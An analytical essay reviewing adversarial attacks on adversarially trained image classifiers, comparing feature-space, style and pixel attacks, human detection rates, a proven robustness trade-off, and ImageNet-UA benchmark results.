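The comparison of barrier methods suggests that these success rates include images the network misclassified before the attack. The two failed alternatives both had a success rate of 21.9%. In the 2021 tests of the style attack, the adversarially trained model failed the top-5 test on 21.88% of images without any attack. Most likely, neither alternative fooled the network on any further images. This evidence is stronger than the earlier comparison with PGD, which weakly suggested the opposite.

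If 21.9% of images were already misclassified before the attack, BIM4 succeeded on about 46% of the rest and D2B10 on about 50%. D2B40's success rate would barely change, at 96%, so the main result still holds. The milder attacks, however, look considerably weaker.

Xu and colleagues ran no targeted attacks on ResNet152-Adv because they considered them too hard for a useful comparison, so the results don't show whether D2B can make the robust network output a particular wrong label.

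### Did adversarial training help at all?

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that existing adversarial training hindered their attack somewhat, although they conclude that it "has little effect". D2B10 made an ordinary ResNet-50 output a specific wrong label on 93% of images, with an L2 distance of 4.26. On ResNet152-Adv, it had the easier task of causing any top-5 error, but succeeded on only 61% of images, with a distance of 6.65. D2B40's distance rose from 7.88 on the ordinary network to 21.84 on the robust one. The networks also differ in depth, but adversarial training probably made the attacker change the pixels much more.

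The robust network was trained to resist changes of up to 16 levels (0.063) in each pixel value. BIM4 stays within that limit, while D2B exceeds it at every setting. The most changed pixel value moves by an average of 28 levels for D2B10 and 56 for D2B40. D2B50's average L2 distance is also larger than any change within the limit could produce. D2B's success therefore doesn't show that the network fails at what it was trained to do.

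At D2B10 and D2B40, most pixel values probably change by at most 16 levels, because the typical changes are 4.4 and 14.4. Rerunning D2B with every change limited to 16 levels would show how much of its success depends on the few larger changes.

A pixel attack could also exceed the trained limit, but people would notice, because it can't hide changes as large as D2B can. On the ordinary ResNet-50, BIM had a preference rate of only 9% when its limit was 8% of the pixel range, or about 20 levels.

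### What people noticed

The table below compares attacks on ResNet152-Adv by how often they succeeded and how often people took the attacked image for the real one.

| Attack | Top-5 success | Human preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| BIM, 2% limit | 37% | About 36% |
| BIM, 4% limit | 58% | 30% |
| D2B10 | 61% | 42% |
| D2B40 | 97% | 36% or 41% |
| D2B50 | 98% | 20% |
| Style attack, shallower setting | 66% | 35% |
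| Semantic attack, 500 steps | 100% | 4% |

The attack's best setting was D2B40, which succeeded far more often than the weaker BIM attack at a similar preference rate. The paper's text gives D2B40's preference rate as 36%, but its detection and transfer tables give 41%. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't spot the fake, they spotted it in 28% of trials by the first figure or 18% by the second. On the same assumption, they spotted it in about 60% of trials at D2B50, so raising the success rate from 97% to 98% made the attack far more visible.

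Xu and colleagues claim that D2B can reach 95% success while people "cannot easily distinguish" the attacked images within a short time. This is fair for D2B40, though a rate of 36% is clearly below chance. Participants saw the two pictures in random order for only 2.5 seconds each, so they had to compare them from memory. They would probably do better if they could study both side by side.

The style attack was as visible as D2B40 but succeeded much less often, at 66%. In 2021 it had caused a 98.75% top-5 failure rate on an adversarially trained model. The encoder probably explains much of the difference. The 2021 attack on ImageNet used the first nine convolutional layers of VGG-19, but the setting with 66% success used only the first three of VGG16. D2B therefore beat a milder version of the style attack, and the published comparison doesn't show how D2B compares with the strongest version.

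The spatial attack, which slightly shifts pixels' positions, had preference rates of 23% and 16% at its two settings. The semantic attack was less conspicuous after only 50 steps, with a preference rate of 29%, but still easier to notice than D2B40.

### The influence of the reference model

Targeted tests on four ordinary networks reveal an important condition for D2B's success. The scores are average logit gaps.

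| Network | BIM4 | D2B10 | D2B50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.91 | 30.29 | 84.52 |
| DenseNet | 49.21 | 20.60 | 60.10 |
| MobileNet | 47.64 | 26.17 | 47.92 |
| VGG19 | 56.64 | −2.33 | 40.49 |

D2B50 matched or beat BIM4 on three networks but did clearly worse on VGG19, where D2B10 failed on average. VGG19 closely resembles VGG16, the reference model, so limiting VGG16's activations probably also limits similar activations in VGG19, whereas a ResNet's activations have more freedom to change. If this explanation is right, D2B works partly because its limits apply to a different network from the one under attack. When Xu and colleagues compared reference models on a ResNet-50, VGG16 gave more natural images and ResNet152-Adv allowed more damaging ones.

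### Transfer and simple defences

Images made to fool ResNet152-Adv also fooled four ordinary networks fairly often. Depending on the network, D2B40's images succeeded on 47% to 60% of attempts and BIM4's on 46% to 61%, so D2B has no clear advantage in transfer at its less visible settings. D2B50's images succeeded on 57% to 70% but were much easier to spot. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such attacks on people, found almost no correlation between how hard an adversarial image is to notice and how many other classifiers it fools.

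Xu and colleagues also tested whether the attacks would survive image processing used as a defence. When they reduced the number of colour levels, D2B40 still succeeded on 99 of 100 images, against 57 for BIM4. When they smoothed the images over small squares of pixels, the counts were 79 and 50. They generated the attacked images without taking these defences into account, so an attacker who did could probably do better.

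JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to shrink image files, was more effective against D2B. At a quality setting of 75, D2B40's success fell to 64 of 100 images, while BIM4 still succeeded on 57. With samples of this size, chance could easily produce a seven-image gap.

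## Why does pixel robustness fail to carry over?

ResNet152-Adv learned to resist pixel changes of up to 16 levels, but the attacks that fooled it on nearly every image changed some pixels by far more. These attacks succeeded largely because training never covered such images. That doesn't explain why some large changes are harmless, or why the network also fails under some small ones.

### What the training objective leaves out

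Because the training objective has no term for images outside the pixel limit, nothing in it rewards the network for classifying them correctly.

A toy classifier makes this concrete. It labels a photograph "day" if the mean brightness is above 0.5 and "night" otherwise. One daytime photograph has a mean of 0.60, which leaves a margin of 0.10. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the mean can't change by more than ε either:

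|mean(δ)| ≤ max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

With the usual limit of 0.063, an attacker can lower the mean only to 0.537, and the label stays correct. Darkening the whole picture by 0.15 lowers the mean to 0.45, which changes the label to "night", although a person would still see a daytime scene.

Further adversarial training would hardly change this. Suppose the classifier computes the probability of "day" from the mean brightness m as

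p = 1 / (1 + exp(−100(m − 0.5)))

For the worst image within the perturbation limit, the model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.977. The loss is only 0.02, so training has almost nothing to correct. For the darkened image, the probability is 0.007 and the loss is 5.0.

Outside the limit, the direction of a change can matter more than its size. If an attacker brightens half the pixels by 0.3 and darkens the other half by 0.3, the L-infinity distance is twice that of the tone change, but the mean and the classifier's label stay the same.

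The coverage argument therefore predicts where a network may fail, but it does not imply that the network must fail there, because robustness can extend past the training limit. For example, Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 kept much of its accuracy against black-box attacks at twice that limit.

### Distance alone does not break the network

In their 2021 tests, Xu and colleagues measured how far PGD, decoding and the style attack moved images from the originals. Each cell below gives the L-infinity distance, then the L2 distance.

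| Network and attack goal | PGD | Decoded only | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.03 / 9.24 | 0.88 / 44.67 | 0.86 / 54.89 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 0.06 / 19.48 | 0.87 / 44.98 | 0.89 / 69.07 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD adversarial training | 0.03 / 1.51 | 0.19 / 1.85 | 0.27 / 4.08 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.03 / 1.47 | 0.18 / 1.85 | 0.28 / 4.72 |
| SVHN, adversarial training with domain adaptation | 0.02 / 1.04 | 0.08 / 1.05 | 0.12 / 2.01 |

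The L2 distances in the last three rows are small partly because CIFAR-10 and SVHN images have only 3,072 colour values.

The style attack moves a photograph far beyond the maximum L2 distance of 24.3 allowed in the ImageNet model's training. Decoding a photograph without changing its style moves it almost as far, and its most changed pixel value shifts slightly more than under the attack. But decoding alone left the model's accuracy intact, while the style attack eliminated nearly all of it.

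SVHN provides the closest comparison because decoding and PGD moved the images by almost the same L2 distance. Decoding left accuracy almost unchanged, while PGD lowered it by 32 points. The decoder's peak change was also larger than PGD's, at 0.08 against 0.02. PGD did more harm because it searched for a damaging direction.

The style attack also searches, but the table does not separate its style change from the decoder's errors. If the two were unrelated, their squared lengths would add, and the style change in the untargeted ImageNet test would have a length of about √(54.89² − 44.67²) ≈ 31.9. This rough estimate from average distances suggests that the style change would exceed the training limit even with a perfect decoder. The attack therefore searches among images that training did not cover.

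### Attacks on features within the pixel limit

These results don't show whether targeting features is itself an advantage. One test is to keep the pixel limit and compute the attacker's loss from the network's activations. If robust networks have a special weakness in their features, such an attack should beat PGD.

Several attacks target a network's internal activations. Ganeshan and colleagues describe one by Sabour and colleagues that changes an image until its activations at one layer closely match those of a different image. A later attack by Inkawhich and colleagues moves an image's activations towards those typical of a target class. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls this method *Feature Space Perturbations*. It is meant to produce adversarial images that also work on other networks.

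Two other attacks have results on adversarially trained networks. The Feature Disruptive Attack, by Ganeshan and colleagues, tries to reverse which activations are strong. At each place in the image, it compares every channel's activation with the average over all channels. It then searches for a pixel change, within an L-infinity limit, that increases

log ‖activations that started below average‖ − log ‖activations that started above average‖

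The attack adds this quantity up over the layers. The true label and the logits do not enter the formula.

Ganeshan and colleagues compared it with two versions of PGD. One raises the loss on the label the network originally predicted, and the other raises the gap between the highest rival logit and that label's logit. The percentages are fooling rates, the share of images whose prediction changed.

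| Network and pixel limit | Feature Disruptive Attack | PGD, loss | PGD, logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing, 8 levels | 80.0% | 85.0% | 87.2% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, 16 levels | 94.3% | 97.0% | 98.3% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3, 8 levels | 99.7% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, 8 levels | 99.7% | 91.3% | 89.7% |

The feature loss was slightly less effective than PGD against logit pairing. It was more effective than PGD against the two Inception networks, but those were hardly robust, since PGD fooled them on about 90% of images or more.

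The feature loss disturbed the ranking of the labels more than the two PGD attacks did. On the logit-pairing network at 8 levels, the wrong label that ended up first had originally ranked 119th on average, compared with 22nd and 11th for the PGD attacks. The original label fell to an average rank of 82, compared with 78 and 11 for the PGD attacks. A feature loss may therefore have a larger advantage under the top-5 rule than fooling rates suggest.

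Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, proposed another such attack. Their Latent Attack alternates between two steps:

1. Find a small change to the activations of an inner layer that makes the rest of the network give a wrong answer.
2. Find a pixel change, within the pixel limit, that reproduces those altered activations as closely as possible.

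On adversarially trained networks, the Latent Attack did about as well as PGD. Accuracy was 47.46% under the Latent Attack and 47.41% under PGD on CIFAR-10, 22.87% and 23.01% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 90.78% and 92.52% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

These two attacks give little evidence that a feature loss exposes a large weakness that PGD misses when the pixel limit is kept. But none of the networks was the robust ResNet-152, and running either attack on it would be a better test.

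Kumari and colleagues also removed the pixel limit by running PGD directly on inner layers, skipping the layers before them. They scaled the permitted change to the activation shifts that pixel attacks typically cause at each layer. Under these attacks, the later layers on their own were generally less robust than the whole network.

A network can be robust to pixel changes but not to feature changes because each layer can stretch or shrink a change. Suppose the early layers multiply any change by 0.1 and the later layers multiply it by 10. A pixel change of 0.06 then alters the output by 0.06, so the whole network looks stable, but a change of 0.06 made directly to the activations between the early and later layers alters the output by 0.6. Adversarial training at the input can therefore make the network stable to pixel changes without making the later layers stable.

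An attacker who supplies an image can't set activations freely, so weak later layers matter only if some image produces the harmful activations. The Latent Attack's results suggest that images within the pixel limit are seldom more effective at this than the ones PGD finds. Style attacks and D2B can use a much wider range of images, so they may reach harmful activations that never arose in training.

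### What does a robust ResNet rely on?

Xu and colleagues suggested that networks give too much weight to secondary features such as colour, sharpness and texture. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested what adversarially trained networks rely on. One of these networks was a ResNet-50 trained with seven-step PGD and an L2 limit of 3, which they compared with an ordinary ResNet-50.

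Results from Chen and colleagues contradict the simplest version of the hypothesis, that a robust network fails because it relies on texture. They tested networks on pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When an answer matched one of the two cues, it matched the shape 70.4% of the time for the robust ResNet-50 and 22.2% of the time for the ordinary one.

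They then altered ordinary photographs in many other ways, using only images that both networks had originally classified correctly. No attacker chose these changes to fool the network.

| Change to the image | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 61.5% | 3.4% |
| Added fog | 64.5% | 3.7% |
| Altered colour saturation | 62.4% | 42.6% |
| Altered brightness | 91.0% | 80.0% |
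| JPEG compression | 82.7% | 86.6% |
| Pixelation | 71.1% | 83.8% |
| Reduction to pure black and white | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Repainting in a random style | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Cutting into patches and shuffling | 58.0% | 34.5% |

The robust network handles lost detail well but fails when contrast is low, and fog also reduces contrast. Across the 15 standard corruptions in this test, fog and contrast account for about nine tenths of the difference in average accuracy between the robust and ordinary networks. Without those two corruptions, the robust network averages 54.9% and the ordinary one 56.0%. The robust versions of AlexNet and GoogLeNet also did much worse than the ordinary versions on both corruptions.

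One plausible reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns. If brightness rises by 0.10 across an edge, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.063 can lower the bright side and raise the dark side until the edge runs slightly the other way. The same attacker can only shrink a 0.20 edge to 0.074, so strong edges are more reliable evidence during training. But halving the contrast of the whole picture turns the 0.20 edge into a 0.10 edge, which the network has learned to ignore.

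In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) examined an MNIST network trained against L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. Its first layer had learned filters that respond only when a pixel value exceeds a threshold of about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1, so perturbations within the limit could not push them across either threshold. This made the network robust to those perturbations, but larger changes to a few pixels could activate the filters.

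The contrast results are relevant because style attacks rescale the spread of each feature channel, much as a contrast change rescales the spread of pixel values. A robust ResNet may therefore be unusually sensitive to changes in spread, one of the two quantities the attacker controls. The comparison is loose, since the style attack changes VGG-19 features and can rescale them only up to a limit, while the contrast change acts on pixels and may be stronger.

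The decoded-only results also fit this explanation, because the robust ResNet-50 tolerates losses of fine detail, such as those from compression or pixelation, better than an ordinary ResNet-50.

Chen and colleagues also found that the first-layer filters of robust networks are smoother. In AlexNet, these filters blocked nearly all the added pixel noise. Smooth filters help less against a broad shift in tone or contrast, because such a shift has little of the fine variation they remove.

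Evidence from individual channels is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues labelled each channel with the visual concept it detected best. After adversarial training, about 10% of the channels they tested in the ResNet-50 had shifted towards detecting colours and textures. This seems to support the secondary-feature hypothesis, but a channel labelled "texture" can also help a network recognise shapes. When Chen and colleagues switched off channels in the robust AlexNet one at a time, its texture channels mattered about equally for shape-based and texture-based answers.

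A preference for shape also gives little protection against changes of style. The robust ResNet-50 preferred shape in the conflict test but recognised only 15.6% of the photographs repainted in a random style. The secondary-feature explanation therefore accounts for contrast better than for texture. The evidence is also indirect for ResNet152-Adv, which is three times as deep and was trained under an L-infinity limit.

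### A proven trade-off between perturbations

Training a network to resist one kind of change can make it more vulnerable to another. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in a simple classification problem that uses the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- The feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
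- The features x₁ to x_d are independent and normally distributed, with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for a positive constant α.

The feature x₀ is strong, while the other features are almost useless individually but informative when added up. Let d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, so that η = 0.02. A classifier that uses only x₀ is right 95% of the time, compared with 97.7% for one that adds up the weak features.

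An L-infinity attacker limited to changing each feature by 2η, here 0.04, can shift every weak feature so that its mean matches the opposite label. This lowers the summing classifier's accuracy to 2.3% but can't change the sign of x₀, which the first classifier relies on. An L1 attacker limited to a total change of 2 can reverse x₀, which lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 5% but barely affects the sum of 10,000 weak features.

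The theorem extends this to every possible classifier. If S∞ is the set of L-infinity changes up to 2η and S₁ the set of L1 changes up to 2, then

½ · [error under S∞ + error under S₁] ≥ ½

No classifier can therefore do better on average against the two attackers than one that always gives the same answer.

The proof uses the two attackers to make examples with opposite labels indistinguishable. When the L-infinity attacker reverses the weak features of an example with label +1, the result has an x₀ typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. When the L1 attacker reverses x₀ in an example with label −1, the result has the same distribution. Any answer the classifier gives on this distribution is therefore right for one label and wrong for the other.

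Let p₊₋ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on this distribution. Let p₋₊ be the same probability when x₀ is typical of −1 and the weak features are typical of +1. The accuracies under the two attacks are

accuracy under the L-infinity attack = ½(1 + p₊₋ − p₋₊)

accuracy under the L1 attack = ½(1 + p₋₊ − p₊₋)

They always add up to 1. Since these are just two of the permitted changes, the worst case can only be lower.

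Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for small rotations and shifts. They arranged the features in a grid, gave x₀ a normal distribution, and let an attacker move it to any of N positions. A classifier that relies on x₀ can no longer pick it out from the weak features, while one that ignores x₀ is open to the L-infinity attack. The average error is then at least ½ minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

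The theorems don't cover style attacks or D2B, and Tramèr and Boneh cautioned that their distributions are much simpler than real data. The strict version may also not apply to photographs, because its proof needs the two attacks to make examples with opposite labels indistinguishable. A person can usually still recognise the llama in both the PGD and style-attacked versions, so some evidence of the true label survives both attacks.

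A weaker trade-off could still arise in practice. Tramèr and Boneh tested this by training a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity changes up to 4/255, L1 changes up to 2000/255, or whichever of the two was more damaging for each image.

| Training | Accuracy under L-infinity attack | Accuracy under L1 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% |
| The more damaging of the two | 65.7% | 62.5% |

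The network trained on both L-infinity and L1 changes was 5.3 points less accurate under the L-infinity attack, and 3.7 points less accurate under the L1 attacks, than the networks specialised for each. This trade-off is fairly small. Under the L1 attacks, the network trained only on L-infinity changes was 46.1 points less accurate than the network trained on both. Most of its weakness therefore came from not training on L1 changes, which favours the coverage explanation. The trade-off between pixel changes and style changes could be larger, but these experiments don't measure it.

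### Weakness inside the trained limit

Some of the ImageNet network's fragility appears even within the pixel limit. It was trained only against attacks with random target labels, and untargeted PGD reduced its accuracy to 12.50% with changes about half as large as the limit.

The style attack's 1.25% is less remarkable beside this figure. The style attack removed 60.00 percentage points of accuracy, and PGD removed 48.75, or 81% as much, while staying within the perturbation limit. In top-5 accuracy, PGD removed about two thirds as much as the style attack. It is therefore partly misleading to describe the untargeted result as a failure of robustness to carry over, because there was little untargeted robustness to begin with.

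But targeted training can't be the whole explanation, because even under targeted attacks, the kind used in training, PGD did only 37% as much damage as the style attack. The two scores may come from different networks, however.

The CIFAR-10 networks are better evidence because both of their training methods use untargeted attacks. Untargeted PGD did about 51% as much damage as the style attack to the network with PGD adversarial training, and 41% as much to the TRADES network. Both networks were substantially robust to untargeted pixel attacks but lost nearly all their accuracy under the style attack. Targeted training made the ImageNet network easier to fool, but the gap between pixel and style attacks also exists in networks trained without it.

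### Do feature-space attacks simply get a larger budget?

One could object that this comparison is unfair to adversarial training. Any classifier fails if an attacker is allowed to change the image enough, and feature-space attacks may change pixels far more than the network was trained to withstand.

The best reply is that in 2022 tests by Xu and colleagues, D2B10 did about as much damage as BIM at the 4% limit with less than half the L2 distance.

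The milder BIM setting, with a limit of 2%, allows a fairer comparison because its L2 distance can be at most about 7.8, close to D2B10's average of 6.65. It succeeded on only 37% of images, compared with 61% for D2B10.

BIM is a poor baseline for L2 distance because it moves every pixel value by the full step, even where the effect on the loss is tiny. Xu and colleagues did not include a pixel attack designed for an L2 limit, which would move the influential pixels more and probably do more damage at the same L2 distance.

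The other problem is that D2B10 exceeds the L-infinity limit under which ResNet152-Adv was trained, though only in a small part of the picture. At an L2 distance of 6.65, at most 7.5% of the colour values can change by more than 0.063, assuming inputs of 224 by 224 pixels. But a few large changes can be enough to fool a network. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network, also trained under an L-infinity limit, kept only 16.4% accuracy against L1 attacks, which can concentrate their changes on a few pixels and don't target features. D2B10 may exploit the same weakness.

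The reply therefore shows that a feature-space attack can succeed without a large total change to the pixels, but not that the limit on activations makes D2B10 effective.

The objection is also weaker than it seems because it measures an attack's budget by the pixel limit, which researchers adopted as a convenient way to keep changes hard to see. D2B40's changes are about as noticeable to people as those of BIM at the 2% limit, yet D2B40 succeeds far more often. The training method was never meant to cover D2B40's larger pixel changes, so that success isn't a fault in the method, but the network still isn't safe against an attacker whose only constraint is what a person would notice.

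## Does adversarial training generalise across attack types in wider tests?

The style attack and D2B come from the same research group. Other researchers have tested adversarially trained ImageNet networks against many kinds of attack, including ones that warp images, add snow or compress them heavily. In these tests, training on pixel perturbations usually gives some protection against attacks not used in training, but much less than against pixel attacks, and almost none against a few attack types.

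### Five types of attack at many sizes

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 networks against one type of attack at a time and tested each network against all five types. They used 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Three of the types limit the change to the pixels by its L-infinity, L2 or L1 distance. The other two work differently:

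- The JPEG attack changes the numbers that JPEG compression computes from small blocks of the picture. None of these numbers may change by more than ε, but the pixels have no limit of their own.
- The elastic attack warps the picture. It chooses a shift of at most ε pixels in each direction for every location, smooths the shifts over neighbouring locations, and redraws the picture.

Each attack type came in six or seven sizes, each double the one before, for 32 attacks in total. The L-infinity limits ran from 1 to 32 brightness levels, and the elastic limits from a quarter of a pixel to 16 pixels before smoothing. All attacks were white-box and aimed at a random wrong label. During training, the attack's size varied at random between zero and a maximum, so every network was also trained on weak attacks.

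Training on the other attack types protected networks against weak elastic attacks, even though warping an image is very different from changing its pixels within a bound. Training on elastic attacks, however, carried over poorly. With limits of 4 pixels or more, it generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered accuracy against all four other types. Increasing robustness to one kind of change can therefore reduce robustness to others in a real ResNet, as it does in Tramèr and Boneh's theorem.

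Kang and colleagues also compared L-infinity training with L2 training, pairing L-infinity limits of 1 to 16 levels with L2 limits of 300 to 4,800 levels. The L2-trained networks did slightly worse against L-infinity attacks and better against all the other attacks. They had not trained on larger total changes, because shifting all 150,528 colour values by one level already gives an L2 length of 388, which is above the paired L2 limit of 300. An L2 attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly, and this greater variety may explain why L2 training carried over better.

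### Why the range of sizes changes the verdict

Adversarial training on pixel perturbations might raise a network's accuracy from 40% to 70% against a small warp but leave it at 5% against a large one. If a researcher tested only one of these warps, their conclusion about whether robustness transfers would depend on which one they chose.

To demonstrate this error, Kang and colleagues removed the small sizes of the L1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the large sizes of the L-infinity and L2 attacks from their results. The remaining results suggested two conclusions that the full results did not support: that training on other attacks gives almost no protection against warping, and that the L1 attack is stronger than the L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks.

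They propose two rules for choosing the range of attack sizes. Training against the smallest size should leave a network about as accurate as ordinary training does. The largest size should either greatly reduce the accuracy of networks trained against it or confuse people.

By this standard, the style attack's results on the robust ImageNet model cover too narrow a range. Xu and colleagues tested milder style changes only on an ordinary ResNet-50, so their results cannot show whether adversarial training protects against them. The D2B results on ResNet152-Adv cover a wider range, with five attack strengths.

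### ImageNet-UA

Some of the same researchers later introduced a larger benchmark, ImageNet-UA, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019). The benchmark measures how well a classifier withstands attacks it was not trained on. A 2023 revision expanded it to 19 attacks, 18 of them new.

Every attack has the same form. A differentiable function A takes an image x and a list of settings δ, and produces an altered image. In the snow attack, for example, the settings control the intensity of individual snowflakes. The attacker can reach the images

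S = { A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε }

and searches among them with PGD, applied to the settings instead of the pixels. These attacks therefore resemble the style attack, but the functions are fixed formulas, so no decoder adds errors of its own.

The benchmark's main score, UA2, is the average accuracy under eight of the attacks:

UA2 = (1/8) Σ Acc(A, ε_A)

Kaufmann and colleagues searched for the most effective settings of each attack and chose three distortion levels. UA2 normally refers to the middle level, at which they ran a human study to check that the pictures still showed the same thing. They did not make the attacks equally visible, so a network may be less accurate under one attack than another only because the first attack's middle level is harsher. Comparing two networks under the same attack avoids this problem.

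The attacks are white-box, and the rules forbid defences that hide their gradients. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks. The L-infinity network was trained with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and the L2 network with a limit of 5, both for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Attack | What it changes | Ordinary | L-infinity training | L2 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
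| JPEG | The numbers behind JPEG compression | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | Positions of pixels | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood | Overlaid rings, like wood grain | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | Colour channels, shifted within horizontal bars | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlaid coloured polygons | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | Resolution, block by block | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
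| Snow | Brightness of added snowflakes | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | Overlaid striped noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Average (UA2) | | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Adversarial training on pixel perturbations raised accuracy under every attack, and by more than ten percentage points for wood, glitch and snow. But clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 54.5% with L-infinity training and to 56.1% with L2 training. All three networks failed almost completely under the kaleidoscope and Gabor attacks, which cover parts of the picture with new patterns.

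The protection is also much weaker than against pixel attacks. When an L-infinity attacker could change each value by up to 4/255, the L-infinity network kept 38.9% accuracy, about four times its average under the eight unfamiliar attacks. That limit was half the one used in training, so the test was fairly easy for the network.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because of its higher average. That difference comes entirely from the JPEG attack; without it, the L-infinity network averages 10.4% and the L2 network 10.2%. This is probably because the transform behind JPEG acts on a block of pixels much like a rotation, apart from some scaling and rounding. A rotation preserves Euclidean length but not the largest single change, so training a network to resist every change of a given L2 length also covers many of the JPEG attack's perturbations. The benchmark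 therefore supports L2 training less strongly than its averages suggest, although Kang and colleagues found that L2 training also had an advantage against elastic and L1 attacks.

A network can gain some of the same protection without adversarial training. CutMix, which pastes part of one training photograph into another, gave a ResNet-50 17.9% accuracy under the elastic attack, higher than with either form of pixel training. Its clean accuracy also rose, to 78.6%. But the network scored only 0.2% under the JPEG attack and 3.0% under snow, and averaged 6.1%.

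### What the original scoring showed

Pixel training appeared more effective on the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, which used 100 classes and targeted attacks, each at six sizes. The benchmark scored a network's accuracy relative to that of networks trained against the same attack, with 100 meaning equal accuracy. On this scale, L2 training raised a ResNet-50's average score from 14.0 to 50.7.

This result and the later rise from 1.6% to 13.9% contradict each other less than they seem to. The older score included weak attacks, against which a pixel-trained network does well, and adjusted for attacks so strong that even a network trained against them fails. The newer score measures plain accuracy at one fairly harsh attack level, on ten times as many classes. The older score is more useful for judging whether pixel training teaches a network anything useful about other attacks, while the newer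 one is more relevant to whether its answers can be relied on.

Two of the older results are relevant to the robust ResNet-152. First, L2 training gave substantial protection against every attack except fog. This agrees with the corruption tests by Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, in which a robust ResNet-50 failed on low-contrast and foggy pictures. Second, as the limit used in L-infinity training rose to 4 levels, robustness to L-infinity attacks and average robustness both increased. From 8 levels upwards, robustness to L-infinity attacks kept increasing but average robustness fell.

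The robust ResNet-152 was trained with a limit of 16/255, well inside the range where the average was falling. A smaller limit might have left the network more robust to unfamiliar attacks, though the newer benchmark supports this less clearly. In that benchmark, a ResNet-50's average rose from 7.9% at a limit of 4/255 to 10.0% at 8/255, and Kaufmann and colleagues give no result at 16/255.

### Do newer networks narrow the gap?

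ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and newer networks do much better on ImageNet-UA. One of them, DINOv2, is a ViT pretrained on unlabelled images. "Pixel attack" in the table means an L-infinity attack with a limit of 4/255.

| Network | Training | Clean images | Pixel attack | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ConvNeXt-base | L-infinity, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
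| ViT-base | L-infinity, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| Swin-base | Not adversarial | 85.3% | 0.0% | 15.2% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | Not adversarial, extra data | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | Not adversarial, self-supervised | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Another table in the same paper gives DINOv2 an accuracy of 27.7% under the pixel attack and a UA2 of 27.2%. The eight separate accuracies average 27.7%, so the values above are probably correct.

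The adversarially trained ConvNeXt and ViT had more than double the ResNet's average accuracy on unfamiliar attacks (UA2). They also did better on the pixel attack, so the gap between the two scores did not shrink. It is 29 percentage points for the ResNet, 31 for the ViT and 36 for the ConvNeXt. The newer networks do keep a larger share of their robustness, as the ViT's UA2 is 45% of its accuracy under the pixel attack, compared with 26% for the ResNet.

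DINOv2 had the highest average without any adversarial training. Three other networks that were not adversarially trained scored between 15% and 20% but failed completely under the pixel attack. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that robustness to pixel attacks and robustness to unforeseen attacks are correlated but distinct.

Under the JPEG attack, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt and ViT kept 39.0% and 52.6% accuracy, against 14.3% for DINOv2 and zero for Swin and ConvNeXt-V2. The snow attack produced the same pattern. Under the kaleidoscope attack, however, DINOv2 kept 46.2%, compared with 2.5% for the adversarially trained ConvNeXt and 8.1% for the ViT. Adversarial training on pixel perturbations may mainly protect against fine, low-contrast changes, and extensive pretraining against large objects that cover part of the scene, but the networks differ in too many ways to be sure.

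Adversarial training on pixel perturbations still seems worthwhile in ConvNeXt, a newer design than ResNet. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt averaged 22.3%, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary one of about the same size.

### Does more data or a larger model help?

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the effect of more training data on a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10. With L-infinity training on the original images and a perturbation limit of 8/255, the network's UA2 was 41.5%. With about a thousand times as many images, made by an image generator, and a limit of 4/255, UA2 was 51.5%. For the corresponding L2-trained networks, it rose from 45.8% to 51.2%. Because the limits changed along with the data, the extra data may not account for all of the improvement.

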